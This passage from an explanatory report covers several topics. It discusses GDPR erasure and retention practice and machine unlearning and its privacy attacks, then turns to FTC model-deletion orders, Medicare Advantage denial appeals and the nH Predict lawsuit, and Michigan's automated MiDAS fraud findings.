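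The survey's 70 percent figure describes only the controllers that answered and cannot represent European organisations generally. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and fewer than one in ten answered. Four of the authorities that contacted the most controllers had response rates between 0.6 and 14 percent, while other fact-finding authorities reached at least 60 percent. Each authority also chose whom to ask, and Denmark's, for example, focused on online casinos. The EDPB suspects that some controllers did not answer because they had no procedure for erasure or feared an investigation, in which case the answers would make practice look better than it is.

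The answers are also mostly self-reported, and some controllers could not say how many requests they had refused. The EDPB warns that untrained staff may fail to recognise an erasure request, so a controller that reported receiving none may have filed a few as ordinary complaints.

### Retention periods, back-ups and weak anonymisation

Article 5 requires controllers to delete data without waiting for a request, but they first have to work out how long to keep each kind of record. These retention periods come from tax law, social law, archive law and many other sources. One controller could not tell which period applied to which data, so it used the longest for everything. Others had no structured way to decide whether they still needed someone's data and left the judgement to individual employees. Some did not tell people how long they would keep their data, so those people could not tell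 when they could demand deletion.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about back-ups. If the benefits agency deletes Pettifer's flag on Monday, loses its database to a ransomware attack on Thursday and restores Sunday's copy, the flag returns without anyone deciding to reinstate it. The EDPB accepts that editing back-ups may be unwise, because they protect data against such attacks, but it expects controllers to keep track of erasures and repeat them after restoring a system. Many controllers had no such procedure and waited for newer back-ups to overwrite the old ones. That can be adequate if it happens every month, but some controllers deleted data from back-ups in stages over long periods.

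Some controllers anonymise data instead of deleting them, often to keep using them for statistics. The GDPR allows this if nobody can identify the person any longer, but several controllers had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. If an agency replaces "Joan Pettifer" with "Claimant 40817" and keeps the list that connects the two, it still holds her personal data. Her date of birth, postcode and payment dates might identify her even without the list. An agency that treats such files as anonymous may keep using them to train risk models long after it should have deleted them, and removing personal data from a trained model is harder than deleting a file.

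Authorities that compared the sectors found that private controllers generally had clearer procedures and trained staff more often than public ones. People are thus less likely to ask public bodies for erasure, and those bodies tend to be less prepared to handle these requests.

### Requests compared with scheduled deletion

Suppose an agency records 12,000 fraud flags a year and must delete each one after three years. From the fourth year on, 12,000 flags expire every year. If nine people a year ask for deletion and the agency grants every request, it deletes nine flags. A program that deletes expired flags each month but misses one in ten deletes 10,800 a year. No realistic increase in requests could close that gap for records that are accurate but old.

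The program depends on the retention period that somebody enters, though. If the agency makes the mistake described above and enters ten years because some other file requires it, the program will still run every month without a fault, but the agency will hold 120,000 flags at any time instead of 36,000.

Scheduled deletion also doesn't help with false entries before they expire. If one flag in 20 is wrong, 600 people a year are falsely flagged. As with mistaken identity in background checks, often only the person concerned can spot the error. People therefore need a right to have such errors fixed on request, and an agency that wants them to use it has to tell them about a flag when it sets one.

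A few requests can also change the rules for people who never make one, as UF and AB's did. Data protection authorities often act on individual complaints too. Finland's authority fined a parking enforcement company €75,000, partly because it had not deleted data it no longer needed, and a court later reduced the fine to €70,000. This pressure is weaker on public bodies, because some member states do not let their authorities fine some of them. The Netherlands does, and its authority fined the Dutch tax administration over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

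Data protection authorities can order the deletion of unlawfully processed data even if the people concerned have not requested it. During the pandemic, the Budapest district of Újpest obtained residents' data from other public bodies to check who qualified for a support payment. Hungary's data protection authority ordered it to delete the data of people who qualified but had not applied, although none of them had asked for this. The Court of Justice confirmed this power in 2024 in case C-46/23. It read Article 17 as giving the person a right to erasure and separately placing a duty on the controller, which applies even if the person has not requested deletion.

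An authority can easily enforce the duty to delete records on time when every record has an end date, because a single database query will list those the agency should already have deleted. Finding incorrect flags among records that have not yet expired requires evidence from outside the database.

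## Trained models: removing a person's data or a wrong label

Scheduled deletion can remove Pettifer's row from the benefits agency's tables, but it does not change a risk model trained on those tables last year. The model is a separate file of numbers. In a simple scoring model the numbers are weights, perhaps 0.8 for a recent change of address and −0.3 for each year on a payroll, and Pettifer's case shifted each of them slightly. Nobody can work out her share from the file and subtract it. In large models, each training step also builds on earlier ones, so a row read early affects everything that follows.

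### What counts as removal

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard, which researchers call exact unlearning. Training often involves chance, such as the random order in which a program reads the rows of data, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained without the removed row. Because the standard describes a procedure, an auditor cannot check it by looking at the finished model and would need the training records.

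Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small, measured difference. For any set *T* of possible models, their certified version requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in *T*) ÷ P(retrained model is in *T*) ≤ e^ε

If ε is zero, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 1.105, so if retraining would produce a result 20 percent of the time, unlearning must produce it between 18.1 and 22.1 percent of the time.

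Getting the new weights close to the retrained ones isn't enough, because even a small difference can reveal something about the deleted data. Suppose Pettifer is the only claimant with a certain rare allowance. A model trained without her gives that column a weight of exactly zero. If unlearning leaves a weight of 0.001, the predictions barely change, but anyone who sees the weight knows that someone with the allowance was in the data.

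### Removing rows from scoring models

Retraining from scratch always meets the exact standard, and for a small model it may take minutes. For larger models, Bourtoule and colleagues divide the training data into shards, train a separate model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. With one million records in 20 shards, each record affects only one model, so deleting it means retraining on at most 50,000 records. They also add each shard's records in slices and save a copy of the model before each new slice. If a shard has 50 slices and the deleted record was in the 40th, engineers can restart from the copy trained on only the first 39.

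In a test on shopping data with 20 shards, this method handled eight deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 percentage points, although starting from an already trained model reduced the drop in accuracy.

Sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard, which would be 60 requests here. If 60 arrive together and are spread at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so engineers would retrain about 19 of the 20 models. Sharding would suit an agency that receives a handful of erasure requests a year, but one whose fraud flags expire by the thousand might as well retrain the whole model on a schedule.

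For models that add up weighted columns, Guo and colleagues calculate the effect of a row directly. Let **w** be the current weights, Δ the pull that the deleted row exerted on them, and *H* a matrix that describes how steeply the model's error on the remaining rows rises as the weights move. The new weights are

**w**⁻ = **w** + *H*⁻¹Δ

The result is exact for ordinary least-squares regression. For logistic regression, which estimates probabilities, a small error remains and could reveal something about the deleted person. Engineers hide this error by adding random noise during the original training, so they have to plan for deletion before anyone requests it. The worst-case error also grows with each deletion. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) develops a related guarantee for models trained on data with very many columns, but allows a small probability that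 the guarantee fails.

Many models that score tables of claimants consist of decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions. Suppose one branch ends with 40 past claimants, 30 of them labelled as fraud, so the tree gives anyone who lands there a score of 75 percent. Deleting one of the 30 only changes the score to 29 ÷ 39, or 74.4 percent. Deletion is harder when a question near the top of the tree was chosen by a narrow margin, because removing one record can reverse that choice, and engineers then have to rebuild everything below it. They can tell which branches need rebuilding if they keep the counts behind each choice. *ERASER* (2023) lists random forests, a common type of tree model, among the few kinds of model with exact deletion methods designed for them. Sharding also works for trees, though without the slices, according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022).

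### Approximate methods for language models

An agency might also train a large language model on its letters or case notes. Retraining the model from scratch for each deletion is too expensive, so engineers usually adjust it instead. *TRACE* (2026) covers the main methods. Gradient ascent reverses training on the unwanted text, so the model becomes less likely to produce it. This can damage the rest of the model, so gradient difference also trains it on text worth keeping. A third method penalises any change in how the model handles the text worth keeping. Negative preference optimisation treats the unwanted text as an answer to avoid and uses a reference copy of the model to keep the process stable. None of these four methods guarantees that the unwanted text has been removed from the model.

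Researchers therefore test whether they can recover the deleted information. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker trains the model again on some of the deleted facts and checks whether the others return. If they do, the method hid the facts without removing them. In a 2024 evaluation that the paper cites, recovery rates exceeded 88 percent. Deleted content can also return without an attacker. *BLUR* (2025) reports that further training on harmless, loosely related text partly reversed unlearning, and that more closely related text reversed more of it. An agency that removes a claimant's letters from a model and later trains it on new correspondence could accidentally restore some of their content.

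Some newer methods are better at resisting relearning. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model forget five topics and then retrained it on two of them. After 1,000 steps of retraining, it correctly answered only 9 of 60 questions on the other three. A rival method designed to resist relearning did much worse in another of the paper's tests. These results concern general facts, so they are only indirect evidence about removing one person's case notes.

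### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even exact unlearning can expose the deleted data to someone who also has the old model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, removed a tenth of the data and fully retrained two language models on the rest. They gave an attacker the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often the attacker recovered the second half exactly. On one benchmark the results were:

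| What the attacker has | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Retraining protected the text well against people who had only the new model. With Llama 2 7B, attackers could get most of what they recovered from the old model alone, and comparing it with the new model added a little. With Phi-1.5, having both models more than doubled the share recovered.

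The attack in *TRACE* needs the internal numbers of the model from before and after unlearning, but none of the deleted text. Unlearning changes the numbers that represent the words in the deleted passages, which gives the attacker a short list of words. The program then assembles sentences to which the old model assigns a much higher probability than the new one does. With Llama 2 7B on one benchmark, it recovered 90 to 96 percent of the deleted samples in full across six approximate unlearning methods. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it recovered 65 to 71 percent.

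Simple scoring models have the same weakness. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that in linear regression the change in the weights points to the deleted row:

*C*(β⁺ − β⁻) = α**x**

Here β⁺ and β⁻ are the weights before and after deletion, **x** is the deleted person's row, and α is an unknown number. *C* describes how the columns vary together, and an attacker can estimate it from other people's data. Suppose the left side is 0.02 for the constant term, 0.68 for age and 0.06 for number of children. The constant is always 1 in the person's row, so α must be 0.02. Dividing the other two values by 0.02 gives the person's age, 34, and number of children, three.

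An agency may need the old model to reproduce a past decision, but it can restrict access to old versions and delete them once the deadline for challenges has passed. For simple models, removing many people's rows in one update should also make it harder to isolate any one person's data, though *TRACE* recovered several samples at once from language models.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that people use "unlearning" for two different aims, removing the influence of training data from a model and suppressing certain outputs. A filter could stop an agency's chatbot from mentioning Pettifer's fraud flag while the flag still influenced the model. The filter might also need to keep her details to recognise them.

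Removing a person's data doesn't guarantee that a model will stop outputting information about them either. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data. When a user enters public facts about that person, the model infers their health status from what it learned about similar people. The researchers conclude that policymakers should not expect unlearning alone to make a model comply with the law, and that courts and regulators may have to accept reasonable efforts with imperfect results. They doubt that unlearning methods will improve much soon.

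*Unlearning That Lasts* gives some reason to be less pessimistic about relearning, but it does not answer the point about inference. The technical objections are also weaker for the models that agencies use to score claimants from tables of data. Bogen and colleagues accept that some methods for such models give the same guarantee as full retraining, and their doubts about feasibility mainly concern generative AI. The point about inference still applies to scoring models, though. If an agency exactly removes Pettifer's row, the model may still give her almost the same score, because it learned from thousands of people like her.

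### When most of the labels are wrong

Unlearning was developed largely to protect privacy, not to correct what a model has learned. Suppose an agency trains a fraud model on 10,000 cases labelled "fraud", and 8,500 of the labels are false. Such a high error rate is plausible, since most of the fraud findings that Michigan's unemployment software made on its own turned out to be wrong. If one falsely accused person has her row deleted, 8,499 of the remaining 9,999 fraud labels are false, which is still 85 percent. Exact unlearning gives the agency the model it would have had by training on those 9,999 labels from the start.

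Suppose 1,000 past claimants had irregular earnings and the agency labelled 400 of them as fraud, 340 of them falsely. A simple model scores a new claimant with irregular earnings by the share of that group labelled as fraud.

| What the agency does | Fraud labels ÷ cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40.0% |
| Deletes one false row | 399 ÷ 999 | 39.9% |
| Deletes all 340 false rows | 60 ÷ 660 | 9.1% |
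| Relabels the 340 as "no fraud" | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6.0% |

Deleting every wrongly labelled row helps a great deal but leaves the score too high, because it also removes 340 honest people with irregular earnings from the data. Relabelling the rows keeps these people in the data as evidence that most people with irregular earnings are honest. Bogen and colleagues likewise suggest that a legal duty to correct data could mean replacing the wrong entries and retraining the model.

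If the 8,500 false labels are spread over 20 shards, each shard has about 425 of them, so every model needs retraining and sharding saves no retraining. Engineers can usually retrain a model of this kind in full, so approximate methods would be a poor substitute.

The difficult part is finding the false labels, because a program can't tell them from true ones in the training table. Somebody has to decide the cases again, or at least a random sample, and the corrected outcomes then have to be entered in the engineers' copy of the data. If the agency can't review every case, it can leave out the unreviewed ones, but the remaining cases may not be typical. The agency also needs the original training table and code, which a supplier may hold if it built the model.

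### Recomputing past scores

Retraining changes a model's future scores, but not those already on file. Suppose the agency investigates everyone who scores above 30 percent. The old model put every claimant with irregular earnings above that threshold, while the corrected model gives a score of only 6 percent for irregular earnings alone. The people the agency has already investigated remain on the list until someone runs the new model on their cases.

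The agency needs to do this twice. It should judge an old decision on the facts as they stood on the day it was made, with known errors corrected, and use current facts to decide whether to investigate someone now. Mixing the two could clear a person because her circumstances have since changed, or keep her under suspicion because of a job she lost after the decision.

When a person's score drops, the agency still has to decide whether the old decision should stand. Bogen and colleagues distinguish a model's output from the use people make of it, such as a magistrate considering a risk score when deciding on bail. If the agency cut off a benefit because the score was high, it should decide the case again, but the decision may stand if an official relied on a payslip that proved undeclared work. Agencies can therefore best use new scores to find cases that need review, starting with people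 whose scores have fallen below the threshold.

### When a model contains personal data

Lawyers still dispute whether the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR covers trained models as well as training tables, though researchers often assume it does. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued in December at the request of Ireland's data protection authority, addresses the related question of whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data, and concludes that it depends on the model. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their personal data from the model itself or obtain it by querying the model. Authorities must consider all the means that the agency or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and the available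 technology.

A fraud model with ten weights, trained on a million people, may well pass this test. A language model trained on case notes probably would not pass without strong evidence. The attacks that compare two versions of a model make the test harder to pass, at least where outsiders could obtain both.

If an agency trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to erase part of the data. Where partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the agency to delete the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. The authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem.

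The opinion also covers organisations that use a model someone else developed. They should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, and check more thoroughly when the model poses greater risks to the people whose data it contains. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. An anonymous model can still reproduce 8,500 false accusations. But when an agency applies such a model to Pettifer, it processes her data, so the GDPR applies to her score.

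### Orders to delete models in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against businesses, has ordered companies to delete models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it first did so in 2019, when it required the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived even partly from data it had collected illegally from Facebook users. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo app company, 90 days to destroy models developed with improperly obtained user data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel report that one commissioner called this a "course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep such technology. A later order required Amazon's Ring to delete algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. By then, the FTC had used the remedy in five cases, according to CyberScoop.

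These orders destroy the whole model, which avoids the technical problem of removing particular rows. They also take away the benefit of breaking the law, which a fine may not. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, accepts that deletion can deter violations and limit continuing harm, but sees a serious flaw in how disproportionate the penalty can be. If a company trained a model on ten million records and obtained 500 of them unlawfully, an order covering any model built "in whole or in part" from unlawful data also destroys all the value that the lawful records added to the model.

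The FTC now seems less willing to use the remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid, which it accused of sharing nearly three million user photos with an outside company. The terms the FTC listed forbid OkCupid to misrepresent its privacy practices but do not mention deleting photos or models. According to Law360, Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures" but that all options remained open. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026 it told an education technology company to delete unnecessary data and limit how long it keeps the rest, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

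Deleting a model would suit some public programmes better than repairing it, for example if the agency cannot find out which labels were false. Deletion would stop the model from scoring anyone else, but the agency would still have to review the decisions it had already made using its scores. If the agency destroyed the only copy before finishing that review, it could no longer show claimants how the model had scored them.

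## Medicare Advantage: appeals against coverage denials

An agency that reviews old decisions has to identify which were wrong, and successful appeals may help it do so. The published figures for Medicare Advantage, an American health programme, are enough to test whether they do.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. An insurer's refusal to cover treatment under one of these plans is an administrative decision because it determines what a public programme will pay for. A plan receives the same amount each month however much care its members use. According to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, government inspectors worry that this gives insurers a reason to refuse care.

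Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorisation for some services, so the insurer must approve the care before it will pay. These services include hospital stays, chemotherapy and stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover with daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. Insurers say the checks prevent waste, and UnitedHealth, the largest of them, argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly because private plans could control costs better.

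### How nH Predict enters a decision

Edna Marsh, an invented patient aged 84, moves to a nursing facility after breaking her hip. Her insurer uses naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages patients' care after they leave the hospital. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the process that follows.

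1. A program called nH Predict estimates, from the experience of similar patients, how long she will stay and what help she will need at home. Suppose it estimates 17 days.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for checking whether she still needs the facility.
3. On that date the coordinator collects her records. The coordinator can extend her cover but cannot end it.
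4. If the coordinator can't establish that she needs more care, a physician reviews her case and decides.

UnitedHealth says its physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse care. Even if that is right, nH Predict's estimate can affect the outcome by bringing the review forward. If Marsh's review falls on day 15 instead of day 22, she may lose her coverage a week earlier.

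Pressure on staff would strengthen this effect. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping the total days for a group of patients within 1 percent of what nH Predict projected. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, draws on reporting by the news site STAT and adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. A coordinator with that target would have little room to disagree with the program.

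### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate and other families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, seeking to represent everyone who lost coverage in the same way.

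The plaintiffs' complaint, quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, alleges that UnitedHealth used AI "in place of real medical professionals". It also alleges that the tool, nH Predict, has an error rate of 90 percent. As Potter explains, that figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, according to the complaint. The figure therefore describes a tiny group of cases and does not measure the tool's accuracy.

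No court has decided whether nH Predict determines who gets care. Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that physicians and clinical staff would make the decisions. The remaining question is whether the company broke that promise, and the court will not decide whether each patient needed more care.

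A magistrate judge's *Order* (2026), issued in March in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's design, care coordinators' incentives and the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth may withhold the tool's source code, rules and data, so the plaintiffs may learn what it was for without learning how it calculates an estimate. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase can't be traced to one or the other.

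Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent the whole group, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can block claims over prices that a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that the request came too late. It also shows that one of the plaintiffs' measures of loss is the extra amount members paid for their plans. An award on that basis would give members money without re-deciding any denials.

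### From denials to reversals

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses figures that insurers report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 percent of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that they reconsidered.

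4,100,000 × 0.115 ≈ 471,500 appeals

471,500 × 0.807 ≈ 380,500 reversals

About 9.3 percent of denials were therefore reversed, and 3.7 million stood. That rate is a share of all denials, many of which were presumably correct, so it is not directly comparable to Michigan's 6.5 percent uptake of expungement, which is a share of people entitled to relief.

Denial rates can also mislead because insurers handle different numbers of requests per member. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests, while Elevance, another large insurer, denied 4.2 percent. But Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth handled one, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

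KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large insurers refused 12 percent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The drop from 81 to 67 percent doesn't show that insurers became stricter on appeal, because the newer calculation leaves out urgent requests and weights each insurer by its membership, not by its number of appeals. Kaiser Permanente reversed only 40 percent, and it has a large influence on the new figure because it has millions of members, even though it received few appeals in 2024.

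### Why the success rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, so the denials they challenge are not a random sample. Two invented sets of 1,000 denials produce the same published figures:

| | People appeal mainly when the insurer is wrong | People appeal at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 130 | 807 |
| Appeals | 115 | 115 |
| Successful appeals | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong denials that stand | 37 | 714 |

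In both columns, 11.5 percent of denials lead to an appeal and 81 percent of appeals succeed. But appeals find 72 percent of the errors in the first column and fewer than 12 percent in the second, so the appeal figures alone cannot show what share of the errors is found.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong on the information the insurer had. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says doctors' offices often supply missing documents only on appeal, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. Insurers may also reverse a denial to protect a plan's quality rating. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the rating. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, has no automatic review, and insurers in that programme reversed 47 percent of appealed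 denials in 2025.

Success rates also vary greatly by type of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports the results of a study by the health department's inspector general of requests for care after a hospital stay. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
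|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Late paperwork and fear of the independent reviewer should affect all three types of facility, so neither easily explains the 95 percent success rate of nursing-facility appeals. That rate may be higher partly because fewer people appeal these denials, and those who do may have the clearest cases. Still, such a high rate suggests that insurers refuse many patients who qualify.

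HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which covers 19 insurers in June 2024, reaches a similar conclusion. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14 percent of them, while insurers denied 11 percent of the requests they handled themselves. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

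That 97 percent does not prove the allegations about nH Predict, because it concerns admission to a facility, while the Lokken case is mainly about ending a stay. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. If so, naviHealth's denials in 2024 have some other cause, such as poor training or its admission criteria. The inspector general asked whether insurers were training and supervising their contractors properly.

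Insurers' representatives also object that the data are old. The Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the programme, told MedCity News (2026) that plans have since dropped more than 15 percent of prior authorisations in Medicare Advantage. That would reduce the number of denials, but it doesn't show that the remaining decisions are more accurate.

### What a random audit adds

A random audit of denials also covers people who never appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's experts reviewed 250 denied prior authorisations and 250 denied payments from 15 of the largest insurers. They judged 13 percent of the prior authorisation denials and 18 percent of the payment denials to be wrong, according to a summary by the American physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022).

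The 13 percent figure has a margin of error of about four points if the sample is treated as a simple random one. At that rate, roughly 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would have been wrong. That is more than the 380,500 reversals, some of which did not correct an error. If 250,000 did, appeals would have fixed just under half of the mistakes. These estimates are rough because the audit covered earlier decisions, but 13 percent is a far more plausible error rate than 81 or 90 percent.

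The reviewers also traced the insurers' errors to clinical criteria that are not part of Medicare's rules, requests for unnecessary documents, and mistakes in manual or computerised processing. The unnecessary requests weaken the insurers' point about missing paperwork, since a file that an insurer calls incomplete may already contain everything Medicare requires.

### Deadlines and care already missed

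A member has 65 days from the date of a denial notice to ask the insurer to reconsider. The insurer must answer within 30 days if the member is still waiting for the care, or within 72 hours if a delay could seriously harm the member's health. After the independent reviewer's decision, a member can appeal to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court, although small claims do not qualify for a hearing.

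These periods are too long for someone already in a nursing facility, so there is a faster appeal for stays that are about to end. The facility must give Marsh a notice at least two days before her coverage stops. She can appeal to an outside reviewer until noon on the day before it stops. According to UnitedHealth's court filing, a patient gets the detailed explanation only after appealing, so Marsh has to decide whether to challenge the decision before she sees the full reasons for it.

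KFF reports that denials of post-hospital care delayed that care by five to six days on average. Patients may have to pay for the extra days in hospital, since many plans charge by the day. If Marsh pays for the facility herself and later wins her appeal, her insurer can refund the money. If she can't afford to stay and goes home, a successful appeal may authorise more therapy, but it can't replace the therapy she missed in the weeks when she needed it most.

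### The federal rules in 2026

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those exist. They may use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or check that care is medically necessary. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance applying these rules to software. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in care, but it may not end cover on the prediction alone. It must consider the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes.

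The guidance addresses the practice alleged in the Lokken case, but enforcing it requires evidence of how an official used a prediction, which the two sides dispute.

A second set of rules, which took effect in 2026, requires insurers to decide standard requests within seven days instead of 14 and to justify any denial, according to Advisory Board (2026), a health-care research firm. By 31 March each insurer also had to publish its approval and denial rates and the share of appeals that succeeded. Insurers need not publish the number of appeals or break the figures down by type of care, so the published average would not show the 95 percent success rate for nursing facilities. CMS has proposed making insurers publish the number of appeals and is testing more detailed reporting by type of service.

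In January 2026 CMS began its own pilot in six states, using tools such as AI to review requests for selected services in traditional Medicare, including skin substitutes and nerve stimulators.

### AI in appeals

Patients can also use language models to draft appeal letters through free services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health, which could help people who find the process too complicated. If the share of denials that people appeal doubled to 23 percent and the success rate stayed the same, insurers would reverse about 761,000 denials a year instead of 380,500. The success rate would probably fall because people with weaker cases would start to appeal, but the number of errors corrected could still rise substantially.

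There is much less evidence about insurers using AI to decide appeals. When an insurer denies coverage on grounds of medical necessity, federal rules require a physician who took no part in the denial to reconsider it, but they do not stop software from summarising the file or suggesting an answer. Insurers' published figures do not show how often this happens. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make insurers report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of technology such as AI.

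## Michigan and Australia: undoing automated benefit debts

Appeals correct decisions one at a time, and only for people who file them. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money, without a proper legal basis, from about 433,000 people. Appeals fixed very few of these cases, and both governments eventually undid the decisions in bulk.

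Michigan's software applied fixed rules, and Australia's divided a yearly tax figure by the number of fortnights in a year. Neither system used machine learning.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

After the 2008 recession, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government billions of dollars, and state auditors thought it might have missed millions in overpayments. These problems led the agency to hire contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. From October 2013, the software could find a claimant guilty of fraud with no human review. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked and called it "by no means a marvel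 of artificial intelligence."

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency, and opened a case when the two did not match.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online, or 14 days on paper.
3. If no reply arrived in time, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant denied any intent.
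4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If the claimant did not pay, it took their state and federal tax refunds, and the agency then garnished their wages.

MiDAS had no way of telling a lie from a mistake, so every finding of intent was an assumption built into the rules.

Many of the mismatches were also false. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on weekly earnings. Suppose a carpenter earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight, truthfully reporting no wages for them. The agency would spread his $6,500 evenly over the quarter, so he would seem to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits.

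CSG, a consulting firm advising the agency, had recommended spreading wages when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, and that the questionnaire state clearly that people had to reply. The agency followed only the first recommendation. Its new form did not warn claimants that silence would count as fraud. Even CSG's version would have discouraged examiners from disagreeing with the software by requiring a manager's approval.

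An official's name on a case did not always mean that someone had thought about it. Staff who made findings themselves followed the same rules as the software. In the case of Kristen Mendyk, a plaintiff, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. But in the log, the final steps carried the label "batch", used for automatic changes, and occurred within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

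### Notices that people never read

According to the same court's earlier ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so many of the people it accused had long since stopped claiming and no longer checked their online accounts. They also alleged that the agency did not check whether it had people's current addresses, and that it regularly demanded between $10,000 and $50,000.

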